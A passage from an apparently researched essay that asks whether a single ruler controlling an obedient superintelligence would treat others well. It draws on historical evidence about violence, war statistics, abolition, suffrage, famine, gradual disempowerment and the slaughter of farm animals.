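| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler is no more selfish than anyone else here. He gives nothing because he has nobody to make the bargain with.

The order changes if people want different things. If their selfish wants can be fully satisfied but their concern for others cannot, one ruler gives more than a crowd whose members each act alone, because only one person's selfish wants have to be met first. Eight billion people with the first ruler's preferences could keep a million dollars each, or $8 quadrillion in all, before giving anything. If people instead give a fixed share whatever it buys, as they seem to now, Davidson and colleagues find that neither coordination nor the number of people in charge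 makes any difference.

Coordination is also difficult. People could sign a contract that takes effect once 90 percent have signed, but each person would rather let the others reach 90 percent without him. In one model by Davidson and his co-authors, 100 million people could each pay $1 for a result worth $900 to them, and the contract goes through 0.001 percent of the time. Someone who saw such a deal coming might even alter his own mind to stop caring about the cause, so that nobody would ask him to pay. Davidson and his co-authors therefore prefer widely shared power under a government that can tax. They concede that people might use that government to fund a shared wish that is not benevolent, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

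## The long-run decline of violence

People in rich countries have far more wealth and security than their ancestors did, so history is a rough test of whether people treat one another better as they gain both. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind has fallen. In a later reply to a critic, *Fooled by Belligerence*, he separates six declines, including those in tribal raiding, violent crime, torture, spanking and wars between developed states. He says they follow different statistical patterns and may have no common cause.

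The decline in violence supports premises 1 and 3 of the optimistic case only if people became less violent because they cared more about each other. If they merely had more to lose by fighting, it is weak evidence of how a ruler whom nobody can punish would behave.

### Homicide in Europe

Homicide has one of the longest records of any kind of violence. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 local estimates of European homicide rates from before national statistics existed with national series from ten countries. The local estimates come from historians who counted cases in court rolls, coroners' inquests and lists of banished men. For example, royal judges who came to London in 1278 recorded 145 killings over the previous 25 years, which is about 15 a year for every 100,000 people if the city had 40,000 inhabitants.

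| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year | Local estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | Mostly national series |
| 20th century | 1.4 | National series |

Each medieval homicide figure rests on a guess about the population and on whatever records survived. Eisner's German estimates drop sharply in the early fifteenth century, probably because historians studying that period had to use trial records instead of banishment lists. But the errors would have to be enormous to produce a fall this large, and one of the biggest makes the fall look smaller than it was. Perhaps only a tenth of homicides in late medieval and early modern Amsterdam led to a trial, so court records probably understate how violent the past was.

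Better medicine has also lowered the homicide rate by saving some victims who would once have died. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and modern doctors could save most people who survive that long. Even if medicine halved the number of deaths, the fifteenth-century rate would correspond to about 20 per 100,000 today, still well over ten times the twentieth-century average. Most of the decline also came before doctors could do much for the wounded.

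The decline therefore seems real, at least in Europe, the only region Eisner's series covers. But homicide rates in most European countries were lowest around 1950 and then began to rise.

### Torture, and deaths in war

Pinker's evidence for the decline of judicial torture, which courts once used to extract confessions, is a timeline of when states abolished it, mostly in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The timeline records changes in the law but not how many people were tortured. Russia, for example, abolished judicial torture in 1801, but Stalin's police tortured prisoners on a large scale in the 1930s.

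Researchers usually measure the deadliness of war over time by dividing the estimated number of people killed by the world's population at the time. According to PoliSciData's summary of one such study, which covers 1900 to 2002, the risk of dying in battle fell substantially after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Estimates for older wars are very uncertain. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) list estimates of 8 million to 36 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, and warn that the usual estimate of 13 million could be ten times too high. Chinese tax censuses recorded fewer people after the rebellion, but perhaps only because fewer officials were left to count them.

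Statisticians also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that this assumes a war in Yemen would kill more people if Canada's population grew. The world's population has grown so much that dividing by it makes almost any steady series of wars look like a decline. The ratio measures a random person's risk of dying in a war, but it is a poor guide to how peaceful rulers are, because a handful of leaders decide on a war however many people they rule.

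### Why a long peace could be luck

Great powers have hardly fought one another since 1945, and historians call this period the Long Peace. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller doubted that it was long enough to show that war had become less likely. According to *An End to War?*, from his research centre, the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he counted about two systemic wars per century over the last five centuries, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the world has a 24 percent chance of going 70 years without one. The chance does not fall below 5 percent until about 150 years have passed, which is how long Braumoeller thought we would have to wait to tell.

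Wars vary so much in size that a trend is even harder to detect. War deaths roughly follow a power law, in which the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α. Clauset examined the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in Correlates of War, the standard dataset, and estimated an α of 1.53 for those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. With that α, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. The few largest wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and the long-run average depends heavily on wars that may not have happened yet.

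Clauset writes that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see a great many tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones, but each war's size was drawn at random from the historical record. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

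That test lets the quiet period fall anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons or the United Nations made 1945 special could ask for a stricter test. If large wars occur at random at their average rate for all 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in a particular 64-year stretch is about 15 percent, which is still unremarkable.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. But a test that needs a century to detect a halving in the frequency of large wars cannot show that nothing has changed. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset says that the rules generating war do not appear to have changed. In his later paper, he claims only that any change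 cannot have been dramatic.

Cirillo and Taleb looked much further back, at 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Their list also includes mass killings by a few dictatorships. Events that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that the world has become more peaceful. They conclude that the data neither support nor contradict a real change.

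In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller tested separately how often states start conflicts, how deadly wars are and how readily small wars become big ones. He found no long-run decline in any of these, apart from a drop in new conflicts when the Cold War ended, as Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports. In Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*, Braumoeller says that states' use of force had barely changed in 200 years once he allowed for pairs of countries that could hardly fight each other, such as a weak state in South America and another in Africa. Without that adjustment, conflicts per pair of countries appear to fall, because each new country creates many new pairs.

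### Signs of a real change

Braumoeller also calculated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13 percent chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle. In a review of the book, Michael Spagat objects that such forecasts extend the power law far beyond any data. He adds that failing to find a difference between wars before and after 1945 does not prove there is none.

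Some tests do find a decline. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled battle deaths in wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change for the better. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as those before it. *After the Hemoclysm*, which uses a different dataset, reports that the rate of new conventional wars fell steeply after 1950. But van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no evidence of a decline when he used untransformed war sizes.

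Battle deaths may also have fallen because armies save more of their wounded, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues in *Dead Wrong?*. Armies historically had about three wounded for every soldier killed, and Good Authority puts the ratio for countries such as the United States today at closer to ten. Suppose a war in 1820 left 1,000 dead and 3,000 wounded. With the modern ratio, the same 4,000 casualties would include only about 360 dead, and most datasets would not count the war because they require 1,000 battle deaths. If every army had improved this much, medicine could explain a fall in deaths to a little over a third of their earlier level. But many armies have much worse medical care than the American military, so medicine probably explains less.

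The dataset may also make the period after 1945 look more peaceful than it was. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Dan Reiter (2020) says that he and two colleagues found several wars from that period that were missing from the Correlates of War data, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961.

Before these studies, Pinker had replied to an essay in which Taleb called the Long Peace a statistical illusion. He says that he was describing the past and never claimed that a catastrophic war had become impossible. He considers luck an unlikely explanation because, over the same period, developed states also shortened military service, spent a smaller share of their income on their armies and stopped planning wars against one another. This is a fair point against Clauset's test, which uses only the dates and sizes of wars. Pinker adds that war may have become less likely while the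 worst possible war has become more destructive, so he thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall.

### Conflict in 2024 and 2025

Later events have weakened some of Pinker's evidence. He wrote that territorial conquest had almost disappeared and that a Russian invasion of Europe was less likely than it used to be. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2020, Reiter had counted seventeen years without a war between states, with Russia's conflict with Ukraine as an arguable exception, and called it the longest such peace since before Napoleon.

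The Uppsala Conflict Data Program uses a much lower threshold for armed conflicts, 25 battle deaths. For 2024, Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) report 61 conflicts involving at least one state, 11 of them wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a slight fall in total deaths. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts, the most since the series began in 1946, and 13 wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but gives a total of more than 255,000.

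The 2025 deaths come to about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide. The Second World War killed about 73 million people in six years, or more than 500 per 100,000 each year. Pinker can therefore still say that the world is much less deadly than it was in the 1940s, but it has become much harder to say that states no longer habitually fight each other.

### Kinder people or better incentives

Pinker credits the declines in violence to five historical forces: the state, commerce, feminisation, wider sympathy and reason. Spagat reads him as saying that human nature, including its dark side, stayed largely fixed while people's surroundings changed. If so, optimists cannot attribute most of the decline to growing goodwill.

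The state reduces violence mainly by changing incentives. A government that punishes attackers gives people a reason not to attack, and those who trust it to protect them have less reason to strike first or take revenge. Commerce also changes incentives, because people usually gain more from trading with others than from killing them. Neither would restrain the owner of an obedient superintelligence, who would have no police to fear and would need nobody's labour or goods.

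However, incentives can turn into habits. The sociologist Norbert Elias, whom Eisner discusses, thought that people learned to control themselves as states pacified daily life and trade made them depend on one another. Someone raised in such a society might stay restrained for some time after the police had gone.

Pinker uses "feminisation" to mean the growing influence of women and their interests. It has more effect on whose wishes count than on what people want. Eisner found that the pattern of serious violent crime by sex changed very little over several centuries, even as violence fell.

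Wider sympathy is a change in values almost by definition. The end of judicial torture may be the best example, because the people it spared had little power to demand mercy. But even torture may have ended partly because judges learned that people in pain confess to things they did not do.

Reason could have reduced violence through either values or incentives. It may persuade people that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's, but it also makes them better at getting whatever they already want. Reiter cites Braumoeller's observation that the Enlightenment, whose humanism often gets credit for peace, also produced modern nationalism.

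Incentives cannot easily explain the whole record. Homicide rates across the Western world rose from about 1960 to 1990, although states remained strong and people were growing richer. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back?* suggests that both the long fall and the later rise may have resulted from changes in a culture's ideals of how to live. This explanation is based on values, but it gives optimists only limited reassurance because it implies that values can get worse within a generation, even among people who are safe and well off.

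### Killing by governments

The state probably did more than anything else to reduce private violence, by concentrating the means of violence under its own control. Eisner puts the average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland between 1925 and 1949 at only 1.4 per 100,000. In the same period, the German state murdered about six million Jews. Those deaths are not included in homicide series, or in series of battle deaths, which cover only soldiers killed in combat.

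A strong state makes people much safer from their neighbours but more vulnerable to whoever controls it. In a population of 400 million, cutting the homicide rate from 41 per 100,000 to 1.4 saves roughly 16 million lives in a century. That is an enormous benefit, even if the state deserves only part of the credit. But the Nazi government murdered more than a third that many people in a few years, counting only Jews, and by most estimates the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed tens of millions more.

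Organisations other than governments also massacre civilians. Uppsala University counts about 76,500 deaths in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on unarmed people. That is the highest figure since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mainly because of massacres in El Fasher, Sudan, by a paramilitary force that had captured the town and so, like a government, had power over its civilians.

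A single ruler with a superintelligence could stop private murder and would have no foreign states to fight, so the number of violent deaths would depend almost entirely on what he did to his own subjects. He might kill few of them if governments kill mainly people whom they fear or who stand in their way, since he would have no rivals. Those motives may explain many political purges, but they don't explain the Holocaust well. Jewish civilians posed no military threat to Germany, yet its government used trains and men to kill them even while it was losing a war.

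## Whether moral progress came from benevolence or from the balance of power

Between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, governments abolished slavery, gave workers and women the vote, and in many countries learned to prevent famine. Optimists can cite these reforms in support of premise 3, because they came as people grew safer, richer and better informed. But many of the people who benefited had also become harder for governments to ignore.

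In *History of European Morals* (1869), the historian W. E. H. Lecky attributed moral progress to benevolence. He thought people's sympathy extends first only to their family, then to their class, their nation, all of humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer proposed a mechanism for this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People evolved to care about relatives and those who return favours. Once they can reason, they have to defend their conduct to others in their group, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else. They need reasons that anyone could accept, and those reasons also apply to beings outside the group. On this account, the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts, grows because people notice they had no good grounds for leaving others out.

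The rival explanation is that excluded groups gained standing when they could make their exclusion expensive, by striking, rioting, voting or fighting.

Both explanations fit the earlier formula for helping a stranger once we add a term p for the loss that an excluded group or its allies can inflict if the powerful refuse a reform. The powerful then agree when w × b + p is greater than c. Lecky and Singer explain reform by a rise in w, the weight the powerful put on the group's benefit, and their rivals explain it by a rise in p.

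For the owner of an obedient superintelligence, p is zero. If leverage explains most past reforms, those reforms are not evidence that he would continue to make reforms. They aren't evidence of ill will either, and under premise 2 even slight goodwill would be enough. At best, the historical cases can indicate how large w was when the powerful had something to lose, and whether it grew.

### The abolition of British slavery

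Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, freed the slaves in its West Indian colonies in the 1830s, and tried for sixty years to stop other countries' slave ships. The historian Lecky ranked this campaign among the three or four perfectly virtuous episodes in the history of nations. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign, mostly through disease, and that it cost the country an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income from 1975 to 1996.

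Most of that cost was lost business. The navy, courts and diplomats took only 0.05 percent of national income, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. The two largest items were the abandoned slave trade, at 0.55 percent, and reduced exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54 percent. These estimates depend on how much trade Britain would have had otherwise, which nobody can observe. The items add up to 1.95 percent rather than 1.78. The difference equals the item for reduced exports to West Africa, so that item may overlap with another.

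Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian sugar economy was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. If he was right, abolition cost Britain little or even made it richer, and is little evidence of anyone's goodwill. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had given up a trade that was still valuable and growing. Kaufmann and Pape side with Drescher and call the decline thesis discredited. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, and both shares were rising. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 percent.

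Britain therefore seems to have made a real sacrifice, but concern for Africans was only part of the reason. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. Many of them believed that God punishes nations for their sins, and many Britons saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as such a punishment. Dissenters also saw the planters as allies of the Anglican establishment that barred them from universities and public offices. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that abolitionists accepted high costs mainly because they wanted to reform their own society.

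Fear of divine punishment belongs in p, even if the punishment never comes, and a ruler who did not believe in it would not feel that pressure. But the Dissenters would hardly have considered slavery a sin if they had not cared about the slaves at all. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, wrote that it would be better to leave the sugar islands uncultivated forever than to work them with slaves.

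Even people who sincerely disapproved of slavery often did nothing about it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that many Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. The American Revolution changed this by starting a quarrel over which side truly loved liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to claim the moral high ground. Brown doubts that a campaign was bound to emerge when it did. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he describes a gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it, and the interviewer notes that many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified and did nothing. A ruler with a superintelligence could act on his principles by giving a single order, which should narrow the gap, but he would still have to decide to give it.

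Abolitionists also needed power over Parliament. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to their cause before 1806. In 1791–92 the movement presented petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equivalent to nearly a fifth of British men, and in 1833 it gathered nearly 1.5 million, almost twice the number of voters. Conservatives found abolition easier to concede than parliamentary reform. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, more than the gap between the two main parties in any election from 1835 to 1857, so neither party could safely defy them. The slaves, who could not vote, benefited from the votes of people who had taken up their cause.

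Slaves also fought for their own freedom. In 1791 they rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and France later abolished slavery throughout its empire. When Napoleon restored it in 1802, his troops reimposed it in Guadeloupe, but the former slaves of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti. They stayed free because they won, not because Napoleon was kinder to them than to the people of Guadeloupe.

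Elsewhere, revolts had more complicated effects. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planter-led militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted the British public. The abolitionist Thomas Buxton then told the Commons that keeping slavery would mean civil war in the colonies. The revolt increased both sympathy and fear. In Spanish-ruled Cuba, a revolt in 1844 led to harsh repression and a law that barred officials from searching plantations for illegally imported slaves.

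Abroad, British persuasion achieved little without force. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade modestly at best. The trade fell most after Brazil, the biggest remaining market, passed a law against it in 1850. British warships had entered Brazilian harbours that summer and burned slave ships.

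### Votes for working men

If a rich elite that controls parliament gives workers the vote, the workers can tax the elite. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models why a completely selfish elite might give them the vote anyway.

In their model, each year is either quiet or, with probability q, a crisis. In a quiet year, a revolution would gain the poor nothing. In a crisis, they could seize the country's wealth but would destroy part of it. The elite moves first. It can give everyone the vote, which it cannot later take back, or keep power and decide how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

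Suppose a poor family lives on $1,000 a year if the elite shares nothing, and would have $3,000 a year in a democracy or $2,000 after a revolution. In quiet years the elite has no reason to share. In a crisis it can offer the family the full $3,000, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger passes. If a crisis comes one year in ten, a family that accepts the offer averages about $1,200 a year over the long run, so a patient family does better by revolting. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it extends the vote, which secures the family's $3,000 in quiet years too.

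If crises came in more than about half of all years, the temporary payments would average over $2,000 and the family would accept them. In the model, a well-organised working class, which can threaten revolution often, is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century. Germany's rulers built a welfare state but did not concede full democracy until 1919.

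Economists call the elite's difficulty a commitment problem, because people have little reason to believe a promise that its maker can freely break. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, adds that the same problem helps bad institutions survive.

The model assumes that the elite cares only about its own income. It therefore predicts that a ruler with a superintelligence, who would never face a threat of revolt, would share neither money nor power. Because this result follows from the assumption, it isn't evidence of how real rulers would behave.

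The evidence that fear of revolution mattered is strong. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A politician who wanted reform for moral reasons would also have appealed to fear when addressing landowners, so the quote is weaker evidence than it looks. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson reject the theory that the elite's values had changed, partly because the timing doesn't fit. Educated Europeans everywhere could read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became full democracies only amid the upheaval at the end of the First World War.

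Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory statistically on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They could not directly measure how much governments feared revolution, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these warned elites and encouraged rebels. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised to widen the vote as revolution spread through central Europe. On average, each additional revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75 percent higher odds of a major reform.

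A revolution abroad might also spread democratic ideas, so the result could partly reflect persuasion. Aidt and Jensen reasoned that peaceful reforms abroad should then matter too, but they found no such effect on the share of men with the vote. When they analyzed the timing of reforms, however, reforms abroad did have an effect, and accounting for it made the estimated effect of revolutions smaller, though still statistically significant. They also calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result. Fear of revolution was probably a major cause of the extension of the vote, but it is hard to rule out that a change of heart also helped.

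### Votes for women

Women's suffrage looks more like a case of persuasion. British women over 30 who met a property test got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. Acemoglu and Robinson credit the reform mostly to changing attitudes, because the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution. The suffragettes did cut telegraph lines and bomb railway stations, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst argued that Parliament grants reforms only when terrorised. But New Zealand had already given women the vote in 1893 after peaceful mass petitions.

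Acemoglu and Robinson also point out that votes for women did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so men had little to lose by granting them. This is encouraging for the optimist. If men could be persuaded under those conditions, a ruler with unlimited wealth might be persuaded to grant much more, since even large concessions would make little difference to the ruler's wealth.

The men who denied women the vote were excluding their own families, since most members of Parliament had wives, sisters or daughters. French women did not vote until 1945, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. If men took so long to make a small concession to their own families, people with only faint goodwill toward strangers might take even longer to help them. Men may also have valued their authority for its own sake, in which case greater wealth would not have made them more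 willing to share it.

### Famine in India

cousin_it's example of the benefits of sharing power is India. He says that famines regularly killed millions there under British rule, stopped at once with independence and never returned.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish ministers who let people starve. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed some two to three million people while the British war cabinet, which controlled shipping, was not accountable to Indian voters. China was also free of foreign rule by 1959, but it had neither free elections nor a free press, and tens of millions of its people starved between 1959 and 1961. If Sen is right, independence protected Indians from famine by making their government accountable to them.

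cousin_it overstates the contrast with colonial rule. British officials in India adopted written rules for relief after terrible famines in the late nineteenth century, and the country had gone decades without a famine on that scale before 1943. Independent India also had American grain and better transport. Voting protected people from famine much better than from ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's normal death rate was high enough compared with China's to cause as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's great famine had.

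Famine relief costs little compared with the lives it saves, so a government that fails to provide it must either care very little about the victims or be badly distracted. The war cabinet was fighting Germany and Japan, an excuse that a ruler without rivals would not have. Still, these were ordinary politicians from a democracy that treated its own citizens tolerably well.

### Who held the leverage

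These cases can be sorted roughly by how much each reform depended on changing minds and how much on power over the people whose agreement it required.

| Reform | Persuasion | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom in Saint-Domingue | Little | Decisive, held by the former slaves |
| British abolition | A great deal | A great deal, held by British voters |
| End of the slave trade to Brazil | Little | Decisive, held by the Royal Navy |
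| Votes for working men | Some | A great deal, held by workers |
| Votes for women in Britain | A great deal | Some, held by women |
| End of mass famine in India | Some | A great deal, held by voters and the press |

British abolition may be the most useful case for judging a future ruler, because the enslaved people who gained from it lived far away and had little leverage over the British government. It suggests that the goodwill of strangers can bring about reform even when it is expensive. But abolitionists needed a Parliament that had reason to fear them, and two generations of pamphlets, petitions and legal meetings, which a sole ruler could ban.

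The subjects of a ruler with superhuman power would have an easier task in one respect, because they would need to persuade only one person rather than a nation. But they would also be relying on him never to change his mind. France abolished slavery and then restored it less than a decade later, once Napoleon wanted it.

### Security and surplus

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell link moral progress to security and surplus, rather than to argument or leverage alone. They suggest that people evolved a flexible moral psychology because, for much of human evolution, strangers could bring disease, attack, or compete for scarce food. People who detect signs of such threats become suspicious of outsiders and loyal to their own group, while people who are secure and have more than they need can adopt a more inclusive morality, which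 Buchanan and Powell compare to a luxury good.

They also doubt that leverage can explain all moral progress. People have come to recognise the rights of those with severe cognitive disabilities, who cannot repay kindness or punish cruelty. A defender of the leverage explanation could answer that disabled people have relatives who vote, but those relatives would have had less success if nobody else had cared.

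This theory predicts that moral circles are widest under abundance. The owner of an unrivalled superintelligence would have no reason to fear infection, invasion or shortage. The theory therefore supports Herd's claim that secure power brings out the best in people, by offering a mechanism rather than just a historical trend.

But Buchanan and Powell think security and surplus only make inclusion possible and don't guarantee it. People also respond to the threats they believe in, whether or not those threats are real. In one of the most advanced societies in the world, Nazi propaganda described Jews as a disease. A ruler who asked his AI whether a hated minority was dangerous could get an honest answer, but he might never ask. And if people form these attitudes mainly when young, a ruler who grew up amid danger and rivalry could keep his suspicions after they were no longer justified.

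### Whether the trend would continue

Modern people may also be poor judges of how much moral progress there has been. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that we judge history by values which that same history produced. If values had changed in some other direction, the people who ended up with them would probably also have seen the change as an improvement.

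This doubt seems weaker for slavery than for attitudes to things like sex or religion. Enslaved people in the eighteenth century wanted their freedom enough to risk death for it. When the people a reform affects wanted it at the time, we have a reason besides our own approval to call it progress. This argument helps less when a reform affects people who do not exist yet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer three explanations of why values have converged on liberal democracy, none of which implies that the convergence will continue. One is that it could be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major conflicts. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be far more authoritarian. Brown's account of abolition makes this explanation more plausible,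 because he traces even abolition to a particular war.

Industrial economies may also favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies grow richer. That advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may conform because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the United States, where the Mormon Church renounced polygamy in 1890 under heavy federal pressure, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Pressure can thus produce sincere beliefs that outlast it, so a future ruler who grew up in a liberal society might keep its values even when nobody could enforce them. But a ruler able to pressure everyone else might change their beliefs in the same way.

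Their last objection is that some groups cannot campaign. Excluded people won many past reforms by protesting, striking and arguing on their own behalf. Animals and people not yet born cannot do this. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain about their treatment, even if it harms them. A mechanism that depends on complaints would fail to protect all of these groups, however well it worked for slaves and workers.

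### When rulers no longer need the ruled

People can have leverage without making threats. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep economies and states serving human interests. One is explicit, such as voting, boycotting or going on strike. The other is implicit, and arises because economies and states cannot run without human workers, consumers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, so a government that impoverishes its people also shrinks its own tax base.

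If AI does the work, states' need for workers will constrain them less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits will have little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without a dictator, as competition pushes firms and governments to replace people one task at a time. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that freedom and private property had proved the best way to produce growth.

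The history of slavery is evidence that being needed does not by itself protect people. Planters depended on their slaves' labour and chained them to keep it. Dependence protects people only if they can refuse to work, leave or fight back. Otherwise, it can give others a reason to oppress them. Machines that replaced all human labour would remove workers' bargaining power, but also the main economic motive for forced labour.

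cousin_it's comparison of Leopold II's two sets of subjects illustrates both points. In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament. In the Congo Free State, which he ruled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and killed people to enforce rubber quotas. cousin_it concludes that a ruler's treatment of people depends mostly on how much power he has over them. Leopold's character was presumably the same in both places, so this seems right about why the Belgians fared better. But Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone to collect it. Leopold's record shows that he cared less about Congolese lives than about the profits from their labour. It leaves open how he would have treated them if there had been no profit to make.

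## What the treatment of animals shows about the powerful

Leopold's Congolese subjects could run away or fight his agents, but farm animals can do neither, and they can't vote, strike or bargain. In the earlier formula for when the powerful agree to a reform, the loss an excluded group can inflict, p, is zero for chickens. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, use chickens as an example of a group that cannot campaign for itself. Skeptics go further and treat animals as the closest existing test of how people behave toward beings they control almost completely.

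The test has one advantage over studying dictators, who are an unusual sample of humanity. Most people eat meat, so the people with power over chickens are close to a random sample, and premise 4 of the optimistic case is nearly true by default. The test's main weakness is that most people think a chicken matters far less than a person, so someone could treat chickens badly and still treat people well.

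### How many animals people kill

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, almost eleven for every person alive, according to *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. The figures come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most of the animals were chickens. The 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. The true total may be higher because some countries report incomplete figures for some species.

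The numbers for fish are much less certain because the FAO records their weight rather than counting them. Researchers estimate the numbers by dividing the tonnage by a typical weight for each species. The website Fishcount gives wide ranges for farmed fish and even wider ones for farmed crustaceans such as shrimp.

| Animals | Killed each year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 88 billion | Counted, with some gaps |
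| Farmed fish (2022) | 133 billion | 86–181 billion |
| Farmed crustaceans (2022) | 630 billion | 310–950 billion |
| Wild-caught fish (average, 2000–2019) | 1.6 trillion | 1.1–2.2 trillion |

The farmed figures exclude animals that die before slaughter, and the wild fish figure excludes illegal catches and discarded fish. More than half of the wild fish caught in 2010 became fishmeal and oil.

"Factory farm" has no standard definition. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) uses American criteria, under which a farm must confine its animals for at least 45 days a year and hold a minimum number of them, which is 37,500 birds for a medium-sized chicken operation. The criteria don't cover how much space each animal has. By this standard, 99 percent of American livestock lived on factory farms in 2022, including over 98 percent of pigs and 75 percent of cows.

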